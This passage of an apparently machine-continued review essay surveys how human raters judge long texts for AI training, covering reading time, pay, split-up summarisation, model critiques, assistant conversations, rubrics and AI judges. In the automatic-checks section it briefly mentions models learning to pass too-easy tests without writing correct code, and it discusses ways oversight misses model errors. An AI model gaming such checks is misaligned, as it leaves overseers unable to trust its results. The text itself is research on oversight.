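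The pilots varied the reading time, but every limit was too short for judges to read the whole story. At an average pace, a judge reads about 6% of a 4,000-word text in 60 seconds and 13% in 120. Judges must therefore search the text instead, and a second minute adds little if the first few keywords turn up nothing useful. The limited improvement from extra time appeared mainly when judges had only the passage, without quotations or arguments to guide them.

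Most judges in the main experiment stopped before their 90 seconds were up, and the pay gave them little reason to continue. A judge who took 90 seconds and was right 65% of the time earned $16.40 an hour, including a 40-cent bonus for each correct answer. At that rate, another 30 seconds would cost the judge about 14 cents in lost earnings, so it would pay off only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 34 percentage points.

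To learn the effect of reading time, an experimenter has to assign it, as Pang and colleagues did. Comparing slow workers with fast ones doesn't show what more time would do for either, because workers may be slow from reading carefully or from being lost, and a skilled searcher may be both quick and right. Pang and colleagues' comparison is still imperfect, because workers with unlimited time also earned a larger bonus for each correct answer, 50 cents instead of 20. But workers with 45 seconds did well on the easy questions included to check their effort, so the bonus is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

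Filtering by reading time has had mixed results for similar reasons. A minimum time can identify people who answered too quickly to have read a text, but it can't show that everyone else read it. In the story experiment, the filter moved coherence scores closer to the teachers'. But when Zhang and colleagues kept only the unscreened workers who had taken long enough to read the text and had finished at least three tasks, agreement barely changed. They assumed a reading speed of 130 words a minute, little more than half Brysbaert's average, so they probably discarded many people who had read everything.

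None of these experiments tested reading times between two minutes and a full reading, so they don't show how accuracy rises over that range. A developer would most want to know about that range for a 4,000-word report.

### Catch questions, bonuses and new interfaces

A catch question is an easy item, mixed in with the real ones, that anyone who is trying should get right. About a tenth of the tasks in Parrish and colleagues' experiment were catch questions. In some, the researchers paired the wrong answer with an argument about a different question. The 6.2% of workers who scored below 60% on the catch questions lost access to the job. The median score was 88.9%. The same pool of workers got about 70% of the real questions right, so most of the mistakes on those questions came from people who were making an effort.

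Catch questions have to be quick to answer, so they can't show whether someone has read a long text to the end. They are more useful with an unscreened crowd. In Zhang and colleagues' first round of tests, excluding the 31% of people who failed the attention check raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. Removing people for inconsistency is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues found that it can reverse majority verdicts, and the new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate.

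Bonuses for accuracy are common in these experiments, but none of the teams compared them with flat pay. The closest any came was during the collection of QuALITY, when Pang and colleagues raised the pay for ten timed questions from $2.00 to $2.25 and the bonus from 18 to 20 cents after the first of six rounds. Accuracy rose by nearly half over the six rounds, but the researchers thought that workers had found better ways to search, and a pay rise of about an eighth is too small to be a likely cause. Bonuses can also backfire when a developer without gold labels pays raters for matching the majority, because a rater who expects others to skim has a reason to choose what a skimmer would choose.

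In the trial by Gooding and colleagues, Google instead paid its six in-house raters by the day, however many summaries they judged, so that they had no reason to hurry. The trial tested a new interface meant to make checking faster. When raters selected a word, the software highlighted it everywhere in the article and in the five summaries they were comparing. Average agreement between pairs of raters (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

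The highlighting may not have caused the drop in agreement. Raters had used the old interface for six months, and the new one also asked them to rank several summaries instead of picking the best. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. All six raters said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it, and the researchers suspect that some praised it to please their employer. The words people highlighted were mostly nouns, which suggests they were looking for matching terms. Matching terms can show that a summary mentions the right things, but not that its claims about them are correct.

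### What a judgement costs

Published pay rates allow a rough comparison. The figures for stories include platform fees, and the others are payments to the raters.

| Judgement | Rater | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a story of up to 150 words | crowdworker | $0.24 |
| Rating a story of up to 150 words | English teacher | $0.31 to $0.44 |
| Answering a QuALITY question in 45 seconds | crowdworker | $0.33 |
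| Answering a QuALITY question after reading the text | crowdworker | $0.73 |
| Checking a claim against a novel the rater already knew | reader | $1.65 |

Pay for expert raters varies widely. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, paid people with training in subjects such as literature and journalism $10 to score nine texts, while *Multimodal RewardBench* paid its specialists $250 an hour.

Screening is cheap by comparison. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find 12 workers, or about $43 each. If each worker makes a thousand judgements, that adds about four cents per judgement.

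On QuALITY, paying for full reading was better value than adding raters. Five timed workers cost $1.64 per question, and their majority answer was right half the time, though the questions were written partly so that skimmers would get them wrong. One worker who had read the full text cost $0.73 per question and was right 91% of the time. The cost was this low because each reading covered 20 questions. With only one question per text, the reading alone would have cost about $4 at the same hourly rate.

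A developer could spread the cost in the same way by asking one rater to judge many responses about the same document. But a rater who misunderstood the document would repeat the mistake in every judgement, so the developer would still need a second reader for at least some of them. Spreading the cost matters even more when the text requires a specialist. At $250 an hour, a specialist who spends 17 minutes reading the drug-trial report costs about $70 before looking at either summary.

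## Trials of help for the reader

A developer can have an AI model do part of a rater's reading and pass on the results, instead of paying the rater to read a whole report. The model can point the rater to the passage that matters and leave the judgment to them. It can also give the rater a verdict, but then the label may reflect the model's reading rather than the rater's. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of help, so it is useful to know what raters in each trial did when the model was wrong.

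### Splitting a book into pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, using comparisons from raters who hadn't read them. The books were mostly novels of more than 100,000 words, and each takes a person about 12 hours to read.

A program first cut the book into about 200 pieces of roughly 450 words, and the model summarised each piece in a short paragraph. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. After about three rounds of joining and summarising, one summary of the whole book remained. At every level, the model had much the same task of condensing a few pages of text, with earlier summaries as background.

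Raters worked on only one step at a time. They read either a piece of the book or a set of joined summaries, then chose the better of two summaries of it. For a piece of the original text, reading took about two and a half minutes and comparing the summaries took about a minute and a half.

Splitting a book saves time because raters don't have to rate every piece, whereas reading all 200 would take more than eight hours. The reward model learned from raters' choices on a sample of pieces and could score the rest. Training on only the first dozen or so pieces of each book and their joint summary worked about as well as training on every level.

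To test the finished model, Wu and colleagues paid people to read 40 popular books published in 2020. These readers scored just over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven and over 15% five. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people, and many read like a list of events.

Raters who see only one piece of a book at a time can miss errors that depend on the other pieces. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A rater with the same passage could easily agree. Raters can also overlook a clue that becomes important ten chapters later, or a resentment that builds up through details too small for any chapter summary.

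Mistakes in lower-level summaries then carry over into higher-level ones. The researchers told raters to judge each summary only against the text it summarized, which at the higher levels was other summaries, so a rater who complied would reward a faithful repetition of an earlier mistake. Omissions also accumulate, since an important detail that is kept at each of four levels 90% of the time reaches the final summary only 66% of the time. The researchers would have liked raters to consult the original text when needed, but the models could not take in enough text at once, and consulting it would have complicated the task.

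In the drug-trial example, the rater who got the piece with the table on older patients could see that the table showed no clear benefit. But the rater couldn't tell from that piece that the summary is for people who mostly treat the over-75s, so the developer would have to include the pharmacist's request with every piece.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) split up the question instead of the text. GPT-5-mini divided each question into smaller ones, answered them and gave a confidence level for each answer. People recruited online then answered the smaller questions where its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On the questions where the model's confidence had been lowest to begin with, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on QuALITY, though that figure comes from at most about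 30 questions, and by 18 points on a test of very hard expert questions.

It didn't rise at all on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI system in it was deceiving anyone. As with the books, splitting the task lost information visible only in the whole.

### Lists of possible faults

A model can also write critiques, which point out faults in an output. This approach relies on faults being easier to check than to find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters looked for faults in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and raters had no time limit. In half the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques written by a model.

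With the critiques, raters found about 50% more faults in about the same amount of time. They criticised 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without them, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of seven instead of 5.6.

To check whether the critiques had led raters to accept bad criticisms, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Other raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the raters' unassisted criticisms and 71% of their assisted ones to be valid, so the extra flaws they found with help were mostly real. Even with the critiques, the text and unlimited time, raters still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

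Most of the model's critiques were about omissions. A comment that Summary A leaves out the patients over 75 would give the rater something to look up in the report. Critiques could therefore be especially useful for long texts, provided that raters check them. Raters took most of their criticisms from the model's list and edited only 15% of those. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task, which proved harder to work with, so their results are about finding faults, not choosing between two responses.

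Two years later, OpenAI researchers tried critiques on computer programs. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), they trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors hid subtle bugs in some of the programs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program.

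Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. On naturally occurring errors, where the advantage was smaller, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

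In a third condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but rarely added any. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped by removing some of CriticGPT's reports of nonexistent bugs, but the joint reviews still contained more of these reports, and more trivial complaints, than reviews by contractors alone.

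Invented bugs are hard to avoid because a critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also makes up more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 partial and complete reviews of a program and choosing one by its predicted quality and length. They didn't know which balance would give the best ratings.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" responses. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only responses in which it had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. The result still suggests that raters had approved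 many responses with serious faults.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings in this experiment. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics could bring new, consistent biases into the labels, which a reward model could learn.

### Talking to a model

In a conversation, the rater decides what to ask. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from QuALITY, with a limit of five minutes each, and others came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions.

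| Who answered | QuALITY | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49% | 57% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 59% | 57% |
| Assistant, best result the researchers obtained | 67% | 66% |
| People with the assistant | 77% | 75% |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 86% | 78% |

On QuALITY, participants mainly used the assistant as a search tool. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the story for an unusual word it had mentioned. Either way, they could check the story themselves in a few seconds. This approach worked less well for questions of interpretation, where the assistant tended to make things up.

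The experiment was small, with only four people's answers counted for each test. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well alone, including one who scored 89% on QuALITY without help. Unlike real raters, participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. They still sometimes accepted confident false claims. On the MMLU questions where their combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

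In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to find out why people with the assistant had done so well. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and participants did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest.

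A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. If people alone guessed whenever they didn't know, a score of 57.2% on four-option questions means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Suppose they took the assistant's answer on the other 57%, and it was right on 57.2% of those. Their total would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The actual score was 75%. The match is not proof, because the assistant probably did worse on questions that people found hard. If it did, good questioning must have made up the difference. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the link between long conversations and wrong answers doesn't show that talking was useless.

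On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no such link, and few participants could have known anything about the story in advance. The same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score. Looking up quotations may explain the difference, but with four participants it could also be due to chance.

### Checking an answer the model has already given

A longer version of the same paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments in which prior knowledge was of little use. Participants answered questions with two possible answers about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers chose questions so that a model's own answer was right 75% of the time, and told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

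In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly.

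The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. People who had read them moved less towards the model's answer in general and were clearly more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it rests on only 96 answers per group because each person had just one question that the model got wrong. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when AI judges were given a debate instead of an adviser who had picked a side.

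Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced together information from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions wouldn't work on a model that was consistently wrong or deceived people competently.

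In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were still no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

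The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Some participants said they concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. In a specialised subject, though, a layperson may miss a contradiction because they don't know what one would look like. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions on GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

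Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged much more widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered good researchers' scores, but it suggests that the answer made people's results more alike.

Bonuses made little visible difference. In the first experiment, half the participants knew about a £6 bonus for questioning the model in a way that another AI could usefully imitate. They were no more accurate than the others, and nobody earned the bonus. In the second experiment, the last 39 participants got $15 for each correct answer on top of $17.50 per question. The research questions had slightly lowered accuracy among earlier participants. This effect disappeared in the bonus group, but the researchers had also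 changed the instructions. Even with the bonus, confidence in wrong answers rose after online research.

### Evidence without a verdict

If people tend to agree with a finished answer when they see one, the developer can leave the answer out. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same by breaking the sentence into claims, searching the web and selecting quotations. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

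The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, a single rater 75.1% and the majority of several raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then compared ten ways of showing raters the AI's work. Raters who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, following it even when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. If people judged the same 280 sentences, this implies they were about 85% accurate on them.

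As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, presumably because they had learned to find it themselves. The forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. A trial lasting an afternoon can therefore give the wrong impression of help that raters will use for months. Checking single sentences also can't reveal what a response has left out.

Xu and colleagues had less success across a wider range of tasks. Combining people's answers with GPT-5-mini's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was about the same whether its answers were right or wrong, so it couldn't be used to choose which questions people should answer.

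The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right and by five points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from people adopting correct answers. Unlike two opposed arguments, the model's two answers can both be wrong.

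Some labelling tools show reviewers a suggested verdict but are designed to keep them alert. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), for example, describes an interface that highlights the claims in a response and shows an AI judge's suggested labels. Reviewers have to choose a label themselves instead of just clicking to approve.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI system had filled in for tables of emissions data. Accuracy was slightly higher when the task required them to correct mistakes (68% against 66%). People with a more favourable view of AI left more of the system's mistakes uncorrected. The accuracy of the first few suggestions made no difference to how people treated later ones.

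### Checking the text or trusting the model

Help that lets raters check the text is more useful for training than its effect on their average accuracy suggests. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. A rater who accepts every answer is 75% accurate, but the model can learn nothing about its mistakes from those labels because right and wrong answers get the same one. A second rater, who accepts 84% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, is only 73% accurate but gives the model some information about which answers are wrong.

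By this standard, the forms of help differ mainly in how much they leave for the rater to judge.

| Help | What the rater can check | What the rater takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of the text | the summary of each piece | the summaries underneath, and the links between distant pieces |
| Critiques | each stated fault | that the list has no important gaps |
| Conversation with quotations | the quotations and the text around them | that the model quoted the passages that matter |
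| Arguments for both answers | whether one side exposes a weakness in the other | facts that neither side supports with a source |
| Finished answer with explanation | only what the rater can research alone | most of the reasoning |
| Evidence alone | what the evidence shows | the choice of evidence |

Raters can also defer to the model when it gives them help they could check. A rater who copies a critique without opening the text defers to the model as much as one who accepts its answer.

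Answering the questions one knows and deferring to the model on the rest will help less as models improve. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right a share m of the time, independently of what the person knows, this strategy beats the model alone by k(1 − m). With k at 43%, the gain is 18 percentage points for a model that scores 57% and two for a model that scores 95%. The real gain is probably smaller, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard. In Xu and colleagues' tests, people were right on half of all questions, but on only about 29% of those that GPT-5-mini got wrong. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people can add something only if they make different mistakes from the model and there is some way to exploit the difference.

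As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes within each piece of a split text. The remaining errors will then more often be in how the pieces relate to each other, where raters can't see them. Models that can take in a whole book no longer need the text to be split, but a rater with ten minutes still does.

The early evidence on critiques is mixed. Saunders and colleagues found that as models grew, their summaries became harder to fault, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster. However, the larger models could still recognise some flawed summaries without being able to state the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink with size. People working with CriticGPT contributed mainly by removing bugs it had invented. Better critics may invent fewer bugs, but the ones that remain could be more plausible.

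Giving raters evidence alone has the best prospects for long texts, because a quoted paragraph doesn't get harder to read when the model that found it improves. But the rater must be able to understand the paragraph, and the model must not leave out passages that count against its answer. The debate experiments dealt with selective quotation by letting an opponent quote too.

Sending only doubtful cases to people also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker made about 236 mistakes. Roughly 125 of these, more than half, were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so no person would have looked at them in the combined system.

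## How much of today's training still depends on raters' reading

In the trials that gave readers help, a person still made the final judgment, at least on doubtful cases. Developers now also train models on scores that don't come from raters. A program can score a model's code by running it, and an AI judge can score a report against written criteria. Both methods still require people to do some reading, but at different points and in very different amounts.

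### Where each training signal needs a reader

Developers still use preference comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists preference selection among the tasks that crowdworkers do to improve its models. Anthropic also uses AI feedback guided by written principles. It has published a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave, and says Claude uses it to produce training conversations and rank possible responses.

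Rubrics are more specific. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often for one particular prompt, which an AI judge applies one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, express the reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the judge's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and K is the number of criteria.

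When an answer is easy to verify, developers check it automatically. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, shows how far a developer can reduce its reliance on raters. The DeepSeek team used automatic checks wherever they could. For everything else, they replaced the usual reward model with the model in training, which graded responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improved its grading along with its writing. The team reports needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". One risk is that a model that overlooks the table on older patients when it writes a drug summary may overlook it again when it grades one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points to similar training signals in other developers'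 recent reports, including Xiaomi's.

| Signal | What scores a response in training | What a person still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons | a reward model | both responses and any source text, for every comparison |
| AI feedback from principles | an AI judge, or a reward model that learned from one | the principles, and enough of the source texts to check a sample of verdicts |
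| Rubrics | an AI judge | the source text, once per prompt, to write or approve the criteria |
| Automatic checks | a program | the problem, and whether the tests or answer key fit it |

In the drug-trial example, a rubric might give five points for stating that patients over 75 showed no clear benefit, three for mentioning their falls, two for the main result and one for keeping to 150 words. Summary B would score 11 and Summary A only 3. An AI judge could then apply the rubric to thousands of summaries, which would save a great deal of reading. But somebody had to find the paragraph on older patients to write the first two criteria. If that person missed it, the judge would repeat the oversight in scoring every summary of that report, whereas with preference comparisons the next rater might have caught it.

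AI models now write many rubrics, leaving human readers to approve them. Approving a rubric is harder than it seems, because a missing criterion is as easy to overlook as an omission in a summary.

Automatic checks need the least reading, but a person still has to choose a good test. If the tests are too easy, a model can learn to pass them without writing correct programs more often, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also notes that checking correctness doesn't determine what else to reward, such as style or the length of an answer. No simple program can check whether a summary leaves out something its readers need.

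### The case for a few expensive readers

These methods support a serious argument that raters' comprehension no longer limits training. Automatic checks let a model become better at mathematics than anyone who might have rated it. For other tasks, an AI judge can read a whole report in seconds, and unlike a human rater, it doesn't get tired or lose money by reading to the end. Training may also tolerate many wrong scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes training in its subtitle as "robust to erroneous rewards". The theory predicts this for random errors, but not for systematic ones.

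Raters judge short texts reasonably well, and a model may learn from their judgements what people value in general, such as accuracy and relevance. The most ambitious part of the argument is that the model, if it can read long texts, can apply the same standards to them. A developer would then need only a few very careful judgements of long texts, to correct whatever didn't carry over.

That could be affordable. A budget of $2 million would pay for 1,000 judgements at $2,000 each. At the $250 an hour that specialists earned for *Multimodal RewardBench*, each judgement could take eight hours, enough to read the drug-trial report several times and look up the statistics. The developer could first train a reward model on hundreds of thousands of cheap comparisons, then use the expensive ones to correct the errors it learned from them. A thousand judgements would also be enough to measure an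 AI judge's agreement with the specialists to within about three percentage points.

For this to work, human labels must still add something that AI labels don't, AI judges must handle long texts, and the specialists must be right on the items that matter.

### What people added to a large preference dataset

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured what human labels add when AI models do most of the labelling. They gathered 40 million preference comparisons, largely from public datasets, and trained their reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. People labelled a small part under strict rules. AI models labelled far more, using similar human-labelled comparisons as examples. The last and largest stage used no new human labels.

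In the first round of labelling, the researchers tested the steps separately. Adding comparisons filtered only by AI models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. With human filtering, the gain was 2.3 points. Giving the AI models human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI filtering without them. Adding another 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not raise the score above the starting model's.

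They then had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

| What the labellers had | Change in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for checking | +3.2 |

The gain in the first row, which describes the ordinary rating task, could be chance, because the three sets had produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart before anyone relabelled them. Most of the benefit came when labellers had to look up facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. This is some of the best evidence that what raters can check affects what a reward model learns, and that better tools help.

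The result is weaker evidence for the value of human reading itself, because labellers could consult strong AI models. The rules forbade relying on them completely, but the labels don't show how often people went along with the AI's answer. The AI models that did the unaided filtering may also have been poor judges, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and newer ones might add more than 0.1 points.

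*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also used human judgements of long reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Training a report-writing system with these rubrics worked better than using general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5. Although the model wrote the criteria, the method still depended on people judging the reports well enough for a model to learn from their choices.

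The Skywork results can't show the same for long texts, because the benchmarks mostly use short ones. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured three of the seven benchmarks and found average response lengths between 195 and 446 tokens.

### AI judges on long reports

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test AI judges on longer work. Its 1,966 outputs average 9,250 tokens, or roughly 7,000 English words, and include research reports, scientific surveys, fiction, long chains of reasoning and reviews of medical evidence. The researchers checked the AI judges' verdicts against those of experts, who had scored, ranked or compared the same outputs.

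The best combination of judge and instructions matched the experts 67% of the time, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56%. Guessing which of two outputs is better would match the experts about 50% of the time, or less often in the datasets that also count ties.

Having reference material such as the correct answer raised the AI judges' average accuracy on the chains of reasoning from 55% to 82%. A rubric raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it on the medical reviews, so a developer can't assume that a rubric will help.

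In one of the failures, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it covered the syntax of simulation software and only a few sentences dealt with orientation. An AI judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The judge received the whole answer, so skipping text doesn't explain the error. It seems to have mistaken broad coverage for quality, as a hurried human rater might.

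Judges could also be inconsistent. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory judgments on 56% of pairs of medical reviews when the researchers swapped the order of the two reviews. This inconsistency is easy to average out by showing each pair in both orders, unlike a bias toward broad coverage.

Some of the gap between AI judges and experts may come from the experts, since even a perfect judge would disagree with labels from people who had to hurry. Chen and colleagues had 640 of the research reports annotated for about $2,260, or $3.53 per report. A report of average length would be about 7,600 words in English and take 32 minutes to read once. An annotator who read each report once and checked no facts would therefore have earned less than $7 an hour. AI judges matched the human labels least often on this set, at 45%.

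The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.2. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better, but general ability was a poor predictor of scores on this test, since GPT-5.2 scored below several models that are cheaper to run.

### Checking AI judges against experts

Developers usually decide whether to trust an AI judge by checking how often it agrees with human raters, so the raters' reading mistakes still affect the choice. Suppose the raters judge 90% of yes-or-no items correctly. A judge that is always right will agree with them 90% of the time, while a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes will agree 100% of the time. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement will pick the one that repeats the raters' mistakes.

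*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) gives agreement figures for a demanding kind of expert grading. An AI model annotated 626 records of AI systems working on scientific problems, and three specialists reviewed only 25 of them (4%). The AI agreed with the specialists 95.7% of the time, while the specialists agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. If the annotations were yes-or-no and all mistakes were independent, these rates would mean that the specialists were right about 96% of the time and the AI more than 99%. But reviewers tend to accept annotations that are already filled in, which would also make their agreement with the AI higher than their agreement with each other.

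In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) examined where such agreement breaks down. They used texts from 14 political science studies, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a passage is about fiscal policy. Thirteen AI models, 165 crowdworkers and the researchers themselves, three PhD students, answered the questions using the same written rules. All but one older AI model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less.

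Five specialists also judged texts in two of the studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts per study where the AI models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the ten where the models disagreed most. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. If each text has a right answer and mistakes are independent, these rates imply that a specialist's accuracy fell from about 96% to 72%. Each percentage is based on only about 40 pairs of judgements, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

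This finding partly supports using a few expensive readers, because disagreement among AI models is a cheap way to find the texts that need a person. But those readers would then spend their time on the items where a single specialist's judgment is least reliable, so a developer would have to pay several specialists per item, and they would often disagree.

Nakamura and colleagues think that such texts, or the rules for rating them, are ambiguous, not that people misread the texts. When the team rewrote one unclear set of rules, agreement among the three researchers rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Clarifying the rules may therefore be more worthwhile than adding another expert. However, the people who wrote the new rules also applied them to the same texts, which probably accounts for part of the rise. Raters can also disagree about a text that isn't ambiguous. The confidence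 interval in the drug trial has a clear meaning, but two raters who don't know what a confidence interval is could easily reach opposite conclusions about it.

AI models can also disagree about texts that people read fairly consistently. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), people's labels for descriptions of group behaviour, such as singing or marching in time, agreed with an average kappa of 0.57, while the AI models' labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.23. When models disagree, a developer can tell whether people also find the texts difficult only by having people read some of them.

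### Does feedback on short texts carry over?

A model trained on ratings of short responses may apply unintended standards to long reports, along with those its developer wanted. Accurate short responses are often also confident and broad in coverage, and raters reward all three qualities. The ratings then don't establish which quality matters when a response has only some of them, as in the answer about the catalyst. As a result, a model that can read a long report well can still reward the wrong quality in it.

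Two experiments had somewhat encouraging results. Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise whole books using ratings of short steps, and in Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, a reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes improved another model's answers about long stories. Neither experiment compared the result with training on careful readers' judgements of the long texts, so it isn't clear how much was lost by not using them.

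Work on training strong models with weak labels is less encouraging, since the gains were small when the task was to predict chatbot preferences. In LongJudgeBench, AI judges' accuracy fell as outputs got longer in three of the six datasets, but did not fall consistently in the other three.

To test directly whether what a reward model learns from short texts carries over to long ones, researchers could train one model on comparisons of short texts and another on careful readers' comparisons of long texts. Both models would then judge pairs of long texts with gold labels, including pairs in which the wrong response is more polished. If the first model did nearly as well as the second on those pairs, a developer could safely leave most long texts unread. Until someone reports such a test, carry-over remains a plausible assumption, and a lot of training may already depend on it.

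### What developers don't disclose

The public record doesn't show how much reading people do for the largest models. Anthropic's section on crowdworkers covers fair pay and working conditions but gives no figures for the length of the texts, the time people have, or the share of comparisons made by people instead of Claude. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give the size of its "minimal" set of human annotations where it describes the method.

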